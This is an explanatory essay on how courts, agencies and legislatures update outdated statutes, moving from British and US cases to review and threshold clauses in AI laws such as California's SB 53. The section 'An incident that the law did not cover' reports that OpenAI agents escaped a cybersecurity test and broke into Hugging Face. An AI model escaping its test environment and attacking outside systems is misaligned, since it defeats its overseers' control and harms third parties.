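Courts cannot put off a case until the legislature updates a statute. When a statute is older than the technology in dispute, judges can read it to cover that technology, which lawyers call updating interpretation, or refuse and leave the change to legislators. A few courts also treat a long-ignored law as no longer enforceable, and the American scholar Guido Calabresi proposed letting judges overrule outdated statutes. In *Warshak*, the case about old email, the court relied on the Constitution, but courts can do that only when an outdated rule violates a constitutional right.

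### Nurses and the Abortion Act

Britain's Abortion Act 1967 made abortion lawful when a pregnancy was "terminated by a registered medical practitioner" and two doctors agreed that certain medical grounds existed. At the time, doctors performed abortions surgically. In 1971 researchers first reported a method that used the drug prostaglandin to bring on contractions. It was less risky than surgery in the second trimester, but nurses did most of the work.

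In *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981), the House of Lords divided a prostaglandin abortion into nine steps. A doctor inserted a catheter into the womb and, later, a tube into a vein. A nurse connected the catheter to a pump, started the flow of prostaglandin, attached a drip of a second drug to the vein, monitored the patient, adjusted and refilled both drugs, and ended the treatment, normally after no more than 30 hours. Nurses carried out all four steps that directly caused the abortion, following the instructions of a doctor who was on call but might never be needed.

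If the doctor had not "terminated" the pregnancy, the nurse was committing a crime under an 1861 statute with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The government had issued guidance that the procedure was lawful, and the nurses' professional body asked the courts whether this was right. The High Court ruled that it was, but the Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. Hansard (1980) records that the minister told Parliament in November 1980 that he was suspending the guidance, and that he reinstated it in December. By then the House of Lords, Britain's highest court at the time, had reversed the Court of Appeal's ruling by three votes to two. Of the nine judges who heard the case at some stage, five thought the nurses were acting unlawfully.

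Lord Diplock, in the majority, thought Parliament wanted to widen the grounds for abortion and ensure that abortions were carried out with proper skill in hygienic conditions. The Act normally required treatment in a hospital, where doctors and nurses work as a team. He concluded that a doctor "terminated" a pregnancy by prescribing the treatment, staying in charge of it throughout, and personally doing whatever accepted medical practice reserved for doctors. He added that the treatment failed in one or two per cent of cases, and that everyone involved in those cases would be guilty of an offence if "terminated" meant only a completed abortion.

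Lord Wilberforce, dissenting, replied that four other medical statutes allowed treatment "by a person acting in accordance with the directions of any such practitioner". He assumed Parliament had deliberately left those words out of the Abortion Act, since the Act was a compromise on a bitterly disputed subject. Lord Edmund-Davies called the government's reading "redrafting with a vengeance". The dissenters probably had the better argument about the wording, but under their reading a safety rule would have prohibited the safer method unless a doctor stayed at the bedside for up to 30 hours.

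### The "always speaking" principle

Lord Wilberforce dissented, but later courts adopted his test. Under it, a new situation can come within an old statute if it belongs to the "same genus of facts" as those Parliament legislated for, or if the statute has a clear purpose that can be fulfilled only by extending it. Courts should be less willing to extend a restrictive Act, and much less willing where the new subject is different in kind. They may not ask what Parliament would have done had it known about the new situation.

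British lawyers now describe statutes as "always speaking". In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Revenue and Customs*, Hamblen and Burrows (2023) explain that courts should generally take account of later changes when they interpret a statute, even ones nobody could have foreseen, unless the text is clearly tied to its own time. They consider it unrealistic to expect Parliament to keep amending most statutes. One of their examples is a 1990 Act that defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then found a way to create embryos without fertilisation. In 2003 the House of Lords held that the Act covered these embryos too, because the phrase specified when something began to count as an embryo and did not limit how it could be made.

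The *News Corp* case shows a limit of the principle. Britain does not charge value added tax (VAT) on newspapers. The publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun* argued that this also covered the digital editions it sold between 2010 and 2016, and claimed over £35 million (UK Supreme Court, 2023). A tribunal found that the digital editions had much the same content as the printed ones and were equally good at promoting literacy, spreading knowledge and supporting informed public debate, which was the purpose of the exemption. It nevertheless ruled against the publisher. An appeal tribunal reversed that decision, the Court of Appeal restored it, and in 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal.

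EU law strongly influenced the result. It allowed Britain to keep the exemptions it had at the end of 1975 but not to extend them, and it required courts to read them strictly. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows therefore asked what defined a newspaper in 1975, and answered that it was printed in physical form and that the buyer needed no separate device to read it. They accepted that colour photographs, computerised printing or a substitute for paper would make no difference. They also refused to rely on the exemption's social purpose, because a rolling news website would serve the same purpose and nobody had suggested that it was a newspaper.

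This test is hard to apply because every newspaper in 1975 was on paper, so usage at the time cannot show whether paper was essential. Lord Leggatt, who agreed with the result, observed that readers of the tablet edition could naturally say they were reading their newspaper on a tablet. He thought the nature of the tax settled the question, not the ordinary meaning of "newspaper".

Lord Leggatt also doubted that courts need a special principle for new technology. He distinguished between four kinds of change:

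- If a word changes its meaning, the old meaning should govern. A statute of 1487 required a jury of "twelve sad men", meaning sober and discreet ones.
- If values change, courts should apply current ones to words such as "reasonable" or "cruel".
- If scientific knowledge advances, courts should use it, as when they accepted that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act could include psychiatric illness.
- If someone invents a new object, its novelty is no reason either to include it or to exclude it.

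His example of the last kind is the bicycle. In 1879 a court held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law against driving furiously, because it endangered pedestrians as other carriages did. In 1880 another court held that a bicycle was not a "carriage" under a law that imposed a road toll. In both cases the judges only had to ask what the law was for and whether its words could cover a bicycle. On this view a statute can come to apply to new things, but its meaning never changes. This account is clearer than the majority's, though it would rarely change the outcome of a case.

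The tax law had already changed by the time the Supreme Court ruled. The EU allowed countries to extend such exemptions to electronic publications in 2018, and Britain did so from 1 May 2020. The judgment therefore settled only what publishers owed for the years before. HMRC (2023), the tax authority, said it would write to other publishers that had claimed refunds based on the appeal tribunal's ruling to ask whether they meant to continue. A company that relies on a court to update a statute may wait more than a decade for a final ruling.

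### Tiny antennas and automatic diallers

The US Supreme Court reached opposite results in two disputes about old statutes and new technology. The first concerned Aereo, a company that let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. According to the judgment in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the company kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, a server assigned one antenna to that person, saved a separate copy of the programme, and streamed the copy a few seconds behind the broadcast. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to perform their works publicly. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment, that its subscribers did the performing, and that each stream was private because only one person could receive it.

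The Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three. Justice Breyer relied on the statute's history. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which put antennas on hills and ran wires to people's homes, did not "perform" the programmes they carried. Congress rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976 largely to reverse those rulings. Breyer found that Aereo had an "overwhelming likeness" to the companies Congress had meant to reach, and that its thousands of antennas made no difference to viewers or broadcasters. He stressed that the ruling was limited and did not decide how the law applies to cloud storage and other new services.

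Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. The shop does not do the copying, because the customers choose what to copy. He accepted that Aereo's service should probably not be allowed, but thought other claims in the lawsuit might stop it. If they failed, he said, Aereo had found a loophole that was up to Congress to close. He also complained that the Court gave no test for deciding which other services looked enough like cable television. Later events partly support him. Aereo tried to get the licence that the 1976 Act gives to cable companies, but the Copyright Office and a federal trial judge both took the view that it did not qualify. Aereo was therefore liable because it resembled a cable company, yet could not get a cable company's licence, and it filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

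The second dispute concerned the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system". Congress defined this as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. In 1991 such machines were tying up emergency lines and all of a business's lines at once. Telemarketers later began dialling from stored lists of real customers. Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, kept receiving texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to one, possibly because his number had once belonged to a user. He sued, arguing that the phrase about number generators applied only to "produce", so a system that stored numbers and dialled them would count.

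At the hearing, several justices raised the Act's age. According to Fox Rothschild's *At what point do we simply say* (2020), Justice Thomas asked when the Court should simply call the statute "an ill fit for current technology". A lawyer for the federal government, which supported Facebook, agreed that an opinion declaring the statute obsolete would resolve the issue, according to Courthouse News. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Court instead ruled unanimously for Facebook on the grammar of the definition. Justice Sotomayor wrote that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress, and that an ageing definition was no reason to abandon the best reading of it. She added that his reading would cover almost every modern mobile phone, exposing ordinary owners to penalties of $500 a call. According to Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, the definition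 now covers only a type of equipment that is itself becoming obsolete. The Act still separately restricts calls with artificial or recorded voices.

Four justices (Roberts, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan) were in the majority both times, so changes in the Court's membership don't fully explain the contrast. The wording of the two statutes explains much of it. Congress gave copyright owners control over transmissions "by means of any device or process", and courts can usually extend a general rule like that to devices that didn't exist when it was written. The telephone law named a mechanism, and a rule written that way goes out of date when the mechanism does.

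### Dynamic interpretation and its critics

William Eskridge, a law professor at Yale, gave the most developed defence of judicial updating in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1994) and an earlier article of the same name. He argues that judges should consider the text, what the enacting legislators expected, and how the law and society have changed since. In his view, a clear text should usually prevail, but where the text is unclear and circumstances have changed greatly, judges should give present conditions more weight than the legislators' expectations. He also argues that legislators cannot foresee most of the problems that will arise under a statute, and that judges inevitably read old words from their own point of view, so they may as well do it openly.

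Textualists think courts should give a statute's words the meaning an ordinary reader would have given them when the legislature passed it. They object that updating statutes in court lets judges amend them without the votes in Congress that the Constitution requires. A statute is also often a bargain, and a judge who extends it to serve its general purpose may give one side something it failed to win. Justice Sotomayor made a similar point in *Duguid*, writing that Congress was broadly worried about intrusive calls but still chose a narrow definition.

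The two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), Justice Gorsuch, a committed textualist, wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress passes it but that new applications may arise. He gave the example of a 1937 law that taxed "money remuneration", under which wages paid by electronic transfer count as money even if nobody was paid that way in 1937. Lord Leggatt draws almost exactly the same distinction. The camps disagree about cases in which the fixed meaning no longer serves the statute's purpose. In those cases, textualists apply the words and leave any change to the legislature.

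Textualism does not make the answers mechanical either. Justice Alito agreed with the result in *Duguid* but warned against treating rules of grammar as binding, which would reduce interpretation to "a series of if-then computations". A more dynamic approach might not have helped Duguid. His reading served the purpose of stopping unwanted calls, but it would have meant that people who use speed dial could break the law. Courts can only choose between readings that the words allow, so they cannot write the new definition needed to solve the problem.

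### Desuetude in Scotland and West Virginia

Under the doctrine of desuetude, a court can treat a long-ignored law as no longer in force instead of updating its interpretation. The idea comes from Roman law, and Scotland still recognises it for Acts that the Scottish Parliament passed before the union with England in 1707. In *M'Ara v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1913), Lord Dunedin required more than disuse; there also had to be a contrary practice so well established that it amounted to a repeal. The doctrine does not apply to later Acts, so in Scotland it can affect only a small, closed group of statutes.

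In the United States, West Virginia is the main exception to the general rule against desuetude. The leading opinion, from the state's highest court, is *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (Neely, 1992). An oil company's manager had embezzled $395,515, and the owner's son, a lawyer, offered not to involve the police if the manager repaid it. When the talks collapsed, the owner reported the theft, and the state bar's ethics committee later sought to reprimand the son. His offer appeared to break a 1923 statute, with roots in the reign of Elizabeth I, that made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting.

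The court held that a criminal statute may become void through desuetude on three conditions. It must prohibit something that is wrong only because the law forbids it, people must have violated it openly and widely for a long time, and the authorities must have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it. To explain the first condition, Neely wrote that the state could still prosecute an axe murder even if nobody had been prosecuted for one since Lizzie Borden's acquittal in 1893, because everyone knows that murder is wrong. But many people would think it reasonable to offer a thief leniency for returning their savings. The court based the doctrine on the constitutional guarantee of due process, because it is unfair to single out one person under a law that everyone else breaks without consequence. It struck down the 1923 statute only so far as it stopped victims and their agents from seeking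 repayment, and dismissed the charges.

Most American courts reject the doctrine because they regard repeal as a job for the legislature, and because prosecutors could otherwise abolish a law by ignoring it. The US Supreme Court took the same position in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). Two laws of the 1870s required restaurants in Washington to serve customers regardless of race. Officials had not enforced them for about 75 years, but the Court held that they were still in force, and they helped to end segregation in the city's restaurants. A doctrine that automatically repealed unenforced laws might have ended these. West Virginia's three conditions might not have saved them, because restaurants had openly broken the laws for decades.

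Authorities may also enforce a law after long disuse. Neely quotes *Poe v. Ullman*, in which the US Supreme Court declined in June 1961 to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because the state had practically never enforced it. That November, police arrested two people who had opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and their case led the Court to strike down the ban in 1965.

A more basic limitation for technology law is that desuetude can remove only rules that people break. When a regulation required a floppy disk, businesses mostly sent one. A rule that wastes time but that everyone obeys will never meet the conditions in *Printz*, which in any case apply only to criminal statutes.

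### Calabresi's proposal

Calabresi, then a professor at Yale and later a federal appeals judge, wanted to give courts a much broader power. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), he observed that statutes had replaced judge-made law as the main source of American law, but that there was no equivalent of the way judges revise their own precedents. He proposed that courts treat an old statute much as they treat an old precedent. A judge would ask whether the statute still fitted the principles in the surrounding law and would probably still command majority support. If it failed both tests, the court could overrule it or take a milder step, such as warning that it would stop applying the statute unless the legislature passed it again. The legislature could always re-enact a statute that a court had overruled.

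Calabresi's proposal would work like a sunset clause that a judge can trigger at any time. It would shift the burden of overcoming legislative inertia from those who want to remove a law to those who want to keep it. Calabresi also argued that courts already got rid of outdated statutes by less honest means, such as straining the text or finding doubtful constitutional violations, and that it would be better to do so openly.

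American federal judges are unelected, but that is only part of the democratic objection. Calabresi's answer to it depends on legislatures being able to restore a law they still want, but a re-enactment faces the same obstacles that stopped the email privacy bill. If a popular bill can fail to pass, a legislature's failure to re-enact an overruled statute is weak evidence that voters had turned against it.

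Critics also worry about notice. People arrange their affairs around the text of a statute, and under Calabresi's scheme they could not be sure it was valid until someone litigated. American courts normally apply their rulings to past events. When a legislature repeals a law, a savings provision usually protects existing rights, but a court that overruled a statute would have to work out its own protections.

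Judges are also poorly placed to investigate whether a law is obsolete. The British Law Commissions consult every department and body that a repeal might affect, while a court normally hears only from the parties and any outsiders who submit arguments. Virginia's accidental repeal shows how much damage an unnoticed connection to another law can cause. Even in *Aereo*, where many companies and associations submitted briefs, Scalia thought the Court could not judge the competing predictions about how its ruling would affect broadcasting and cloud storage.

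Calabresi tried a version of the idea as a judge. In *Quill v. Vacco* (1996), his court struck down New York's ban on doctors helping terminally ill patients to die. He agreed with the result, but his reason was that the ban dated from the nineteenth century and its original reasons had weakened. He would have let the legislature pass it again if it gave current reasons. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment in 1997, and American courts have not adopted the general power he proposed.

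### How often Congress responds

Judges who refuse to update a statute usually say that the legislature can do it. In the cable television dispute, Congress changed the law eight years after the first ruling. In *Overriding Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions* (1991), Eskridge found that Congress had overridden more than 120 of the Supreme Court's statutory decisions between 1967 and 1990, considerably more than scholars had assumed.

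Matthew Christiansen and Eskridge later extended the count to 2011 in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions* (2014). They found about 275 overrides, with a peak in the 1990s and a steep fall after 1998. In most of them, Congress was updating a statute's policy rather than rebuking the Court, often as part of a larger bill, and changed the result of a decision in the process.

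Richard Hasen, another law professor, used a different method in *End of the Dialogue?* (2013). By his count, overrides fell from an average of about twelve in each two-year Congress between 1975 and 1990 to fewer than three between 2001 and 2012. He disagrees with Christiansen and Eskridge about the 1990s but agrees that overrides dropped afterward. Hasen blames the growing hostility between the parties. The Court also decides fewer cases, but its caseload fell by about half, from roughly 150 a year in the early 1980s to about 80 in the 2000s, while overrides fell by about three quarters.

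These studies count only Congress's responses to Supreme Court decisions, so they miss statutes that became outdated without reaching the Court. They still weaken the argument that courts can safely leave updating to Congress. But they do not show that courts would update statutes well, and Congress has also become less likely to correct a court that updates one badly.

### Agencies, and what *Loper Bright* changed

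Agencies have done much of the updating of American statutes. Jody Freeman and David Spence argue in *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014) that when Congress stops passing major laws, agencies adapt the ones they have. Their two main examples are the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency. The commission moved from setting electricity prices by cost to overseeing competitive markets, relying on a 1935 statute that requires "just and reasonable" rates. The EPA applied the Clean Air Act of 1970 to greenhouse gases. Freeman and Spence think agencies are better at this than courts because they have expert staff, consult the public, and have to take account of Congress, the president and the courts.

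The Clean Air Act also contains fixed numbers that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not change. Some of the act's permit rules apply to any plant that emits 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, which is a lot for most pollutants but very little for carbon dioxide. The EPA estimated that applying these thresholds literally would raise the number of sites needing one type of permit from fewer than 15,000 to about 6 million, so it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rewrite clear numbers in a statute, but it let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases from large plants that needed permits for other pollutants anyway.

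Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and the agency could later change that reading. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did this with broadband. Under definitions that Congress wrote in 1996, broadband is either a "telecommunications service", which the FCC can regulate heavily, or an "information service", which it cannot. The FCC switched between the two classifications in 2015, 2017 and 2024, mostly as control of the White House changed.

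The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress passes it, and that judges must find it for themselves. Courts may still consider an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has held it ever since, so a new reading of an old statute carries less weight. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's latest broadband rules. Officials have since used the decision as a test for finding regulations to repeal, sometimes with the help of AI.

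Agencies keep some room to adapt. *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions based on *Chevron* in place, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by using words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The electricity regulator's 1935 statute gives this kind of discretion. An agency whose powers depend on a technical definition has much less room to adapt.

Nobody sent text messages to phones when Congress passed the telephone law of 1991, but in 2003 the FCC decided that a text counts as a call. In *Duguid* the Supreme Court assumed that the FCC was right because neither side disputed it, although SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Thomas asked at the hearing why a text should count as a call. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about online faxes, the Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's readings of the law. Within weeks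 a federal judge in Illinois ruled that a text is not a "telephone call" under the part of the law that protects people on the do-not-call list, while judges elsewhere have held that it is.

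## Expiry, review and updating clauses in laws about AI

The Clean Air Act dispute was about whether an agency could change a number that Congress had written into a statute. Recent laws about advanced AI also contain fixed numbers, which their drafters expected to become outdated. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. None of the three expires on a set date, so they depend on their review and updating clauses to stay current.

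### What each law allows without a new statute

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that sort job applications, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report by August 2028 on whether the high-risk list needs new subject areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must repeat both reports every four years.

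The Commission can also change parts of the Act by issuing a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. For example, it can add a use to the high-risk list if the use belongs to an area already listed and is at least as dangerous as the uses there. Adding a new area or a new ban requires ordinary legislation. The Act's expiry date applies only to these updating powers, which last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

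The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception.

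California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

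Earlier proposals gave officials more power. Under SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have reset the definition by regulation, and the old definition would have applied until then, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. In July 2025, SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A later Assembly analysis shows that by September, the Department of Technology could only offer guidance to the legislature.

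New York's legislature passed a different text in June 2025, aimed at companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in March 2026 they brought its definitions close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules but probably cannot change a number in the statute itself. The act also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's deadlines vary with severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

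| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk | Model counts as a frontier model | Model counts as a frontier model |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, subject to objection | The legislature | The legislature |
| Can officials cover a model below it? | Yes | No | No |

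### Why the laws count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform to train a model. During the main stage, called pretraining, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the prediction slightly. A common estimate for this stage is six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of training text would therefore need about 10^26 operations.

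A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the lower rate, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $140 million.

Legislators would have preferred to measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody knows that before training it. Larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and a developer planning such a run knows its approximate size in advance. Outsiders can roughly check that figure against the developer's chips and electricity use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and says regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures. California took its threshold from an executive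 order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, advised policymakers to be ready to replace the measure used in a legal threshold as well as the number. SB 53 makes that difficult. When the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three criteria. A test of what the finished model can do fails at least the first, even though it might track the danger better.

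### How the threshold goes out of date

As chips become cheaper and companies buy more of them, more models exceed any fixed threshold for training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

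Developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a model that needed 10^26 operations when a legislature set the threshold would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The later model would be just as capable but far below California's threshold.

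This has already happened to some of the leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, although legislators chose the measure partly because outsiders could check it.

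The total seems to use the same counting method as California's definition. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on social media that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. That stage can add a great deal of ability for relatively little computing. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

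California's definition of a frontier model excludes models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the National Law Review describes as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and summarize for the state the risks of using such models internally. Developers with less revenue must publish a shorter transparency report, and both groups must report critical safety incidents.

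Anthropic probably still counts as a large frontier developer, because training one model above SB 53's threshold is enough and its largest models may well exceed it. Its duties for frontier models do not cover its smaller models, though. A rival that kept every model just below the threshold would have no duties under the law, even if its models were equally capable. In Europe, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would still be well above the threshold, and the Commission could designate a model that fell below it. The gap in SB 53 is the strongest practical argument for letting officials consider more than the amount of computation used in training.

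Whether California should lower its threshold depends on what the law is for. The statute tells the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests the threshold should follow the most advanced models. But last year's frontier model can do as much harm as it could when it was new. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The yearly recommendations concern the definitions, and no clause requires anyone to report when those models have reached that point.

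The department closed its public consultation on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures, and its first report is due less than a month after he published them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date every year to 2039 and no end date. This adds another recurring report to those that California's agencies already owe, many of which they may never have filed.

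### An incident that the law did not cover

Other definitions in SB 53 also became outdated quickly. In July 2026, less than seven months after the law took effect, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the hack did not meet the act's reporting threshold. Under the act, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack caused neither.

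The incident prompted the push for revision. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the Governor of California announced recommendations for mandatory standards, continuing outside oversight, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Legislators would have to enact most of this. The yearly clause could not have led to these recommendations, because it covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers.

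### Colorado rewrites a law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Companies that built or used AI for such decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those using it would also have had to assess each system's impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

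Legislators had almost two years to amend the act. A task force looked for changes that businesses and consumer groups could both accept, but a bill to make changes failed in May 2025. Polis then called a special session for August, mainly about the state budget. Negotiators again failed to agree on a rewrite, so legislators postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, weeks before that date, they repealed the original scheme and passed a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system contributes to an important decision, explain decisions that go against them and offer a human review.

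The delayed start date let legislators correct the law before anyone had to comply, without removing protections people already relied on. It also spared businesses from building compliance systems for rules that would soon change. But nobody found out whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination, or what they would have cost. The arguments that led to the repeal relied on forecasts, many of them supplied by companies that opposed the act. A review a few years after the law took effect could have examined real decisions, though it might have come late.

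### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU followed a similar course with the AI Act's high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to be able to comply by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies were late in producing them. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also overdue and, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, were still in draft in July 2026.

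In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the digital omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a final date if it never did. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Tying the start date to standards fits the reason for the delay, but it would have given the Commission control over when the duties began and left companies unsure which date to plan for.

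Parliament adopted the final text of the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the deadline it postponed. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The omnibus also banned two more practices, which concern AI-made sexual images of people who have not consented and of children. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the omnibus made eleven changes, none of which undid a rule already in force.

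The delay weakens the review clause. The first report on the high-risk areas under Article 112 is due on 2 August 2028, the day the duties for built-in AI begin and only eight months after those for stand-alone systems. The Commission will therefore have little experience to report, and the next report is due four years later. The yearly check of the lists can fill some of the gap, but it will not show whether the duties work.

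### Whether AI laws should expire

The case for expiry dates is stronger for AI laws than for most others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting may expose society to serious harm. An expiry date is one answer, since it lets legislators act now without committing themselves for decades. It may also win over opponents who would block a permanent law, and it forces a vote, which California's yearly recommendations do not. After less than a year, SB 53's threshold and its definition of an incident already need attention.

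SB 53 deals with the dilemma differently, by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks so that later laws can be based on better evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also favours compulsory disclosure as a first step, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. An early expiry date would weaken this approach, because the disclosures would stop just when legislators needed them to decide on renewal.

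The more serious objection is that the companies an AI law regulates can benefit when legislators let it expire. When America's cybersecurity information-sharing law lapsed, companies lost their legal protection and pressed Congress to restore it. If SB 53 lapsed, companies would be released from duties, and the public, whom the law protects, has no comparable lobby. In Colorado and the EU, inaction would have brought new duties into force, so businesses had a strong reason to demand a vote, and legislators narrowly met both deadlines. With an expiry date, the same businesses could get what they wanted by waiting. OpenAI's request for a stronger law is evidence that companies do not always want less regulation, but it came a month after its own agents had caused a scandal, so it is weak evidence of what the industry would want in a year without one.

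Renewing an AI law after it expired would also do little to make up for the lapse. Congress could retroactively protect companies for information they had shared during a lapse, but no legislature can retroactively make a developer assess a model before releasing it. A savings provision would preserve only the duties that had arisen before the expiry date.

These objections apply to expiry dates for the duties themselves. An expiry date for the threshold would be less dangerous if a stricter threshold replaced it automatically. California could, for example, provide that its threshold falls to 10^25 after two years unless the legislature chooses another figure. SB 1047 would instead have kept the old definition in force until the agency acted. With a stricter fallback, large developers would want the legislature to act on the department's recommendations, and the public would stay protected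 if the legislature did nothing. Companies would probably lobby for a figure high enough to exempt most of their models. To resist that, the department would need the companies' actual training figures, but Anthropic published its own only in outline, and did so voluntarily.

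## How AI searches a legal code, and how accurate it is

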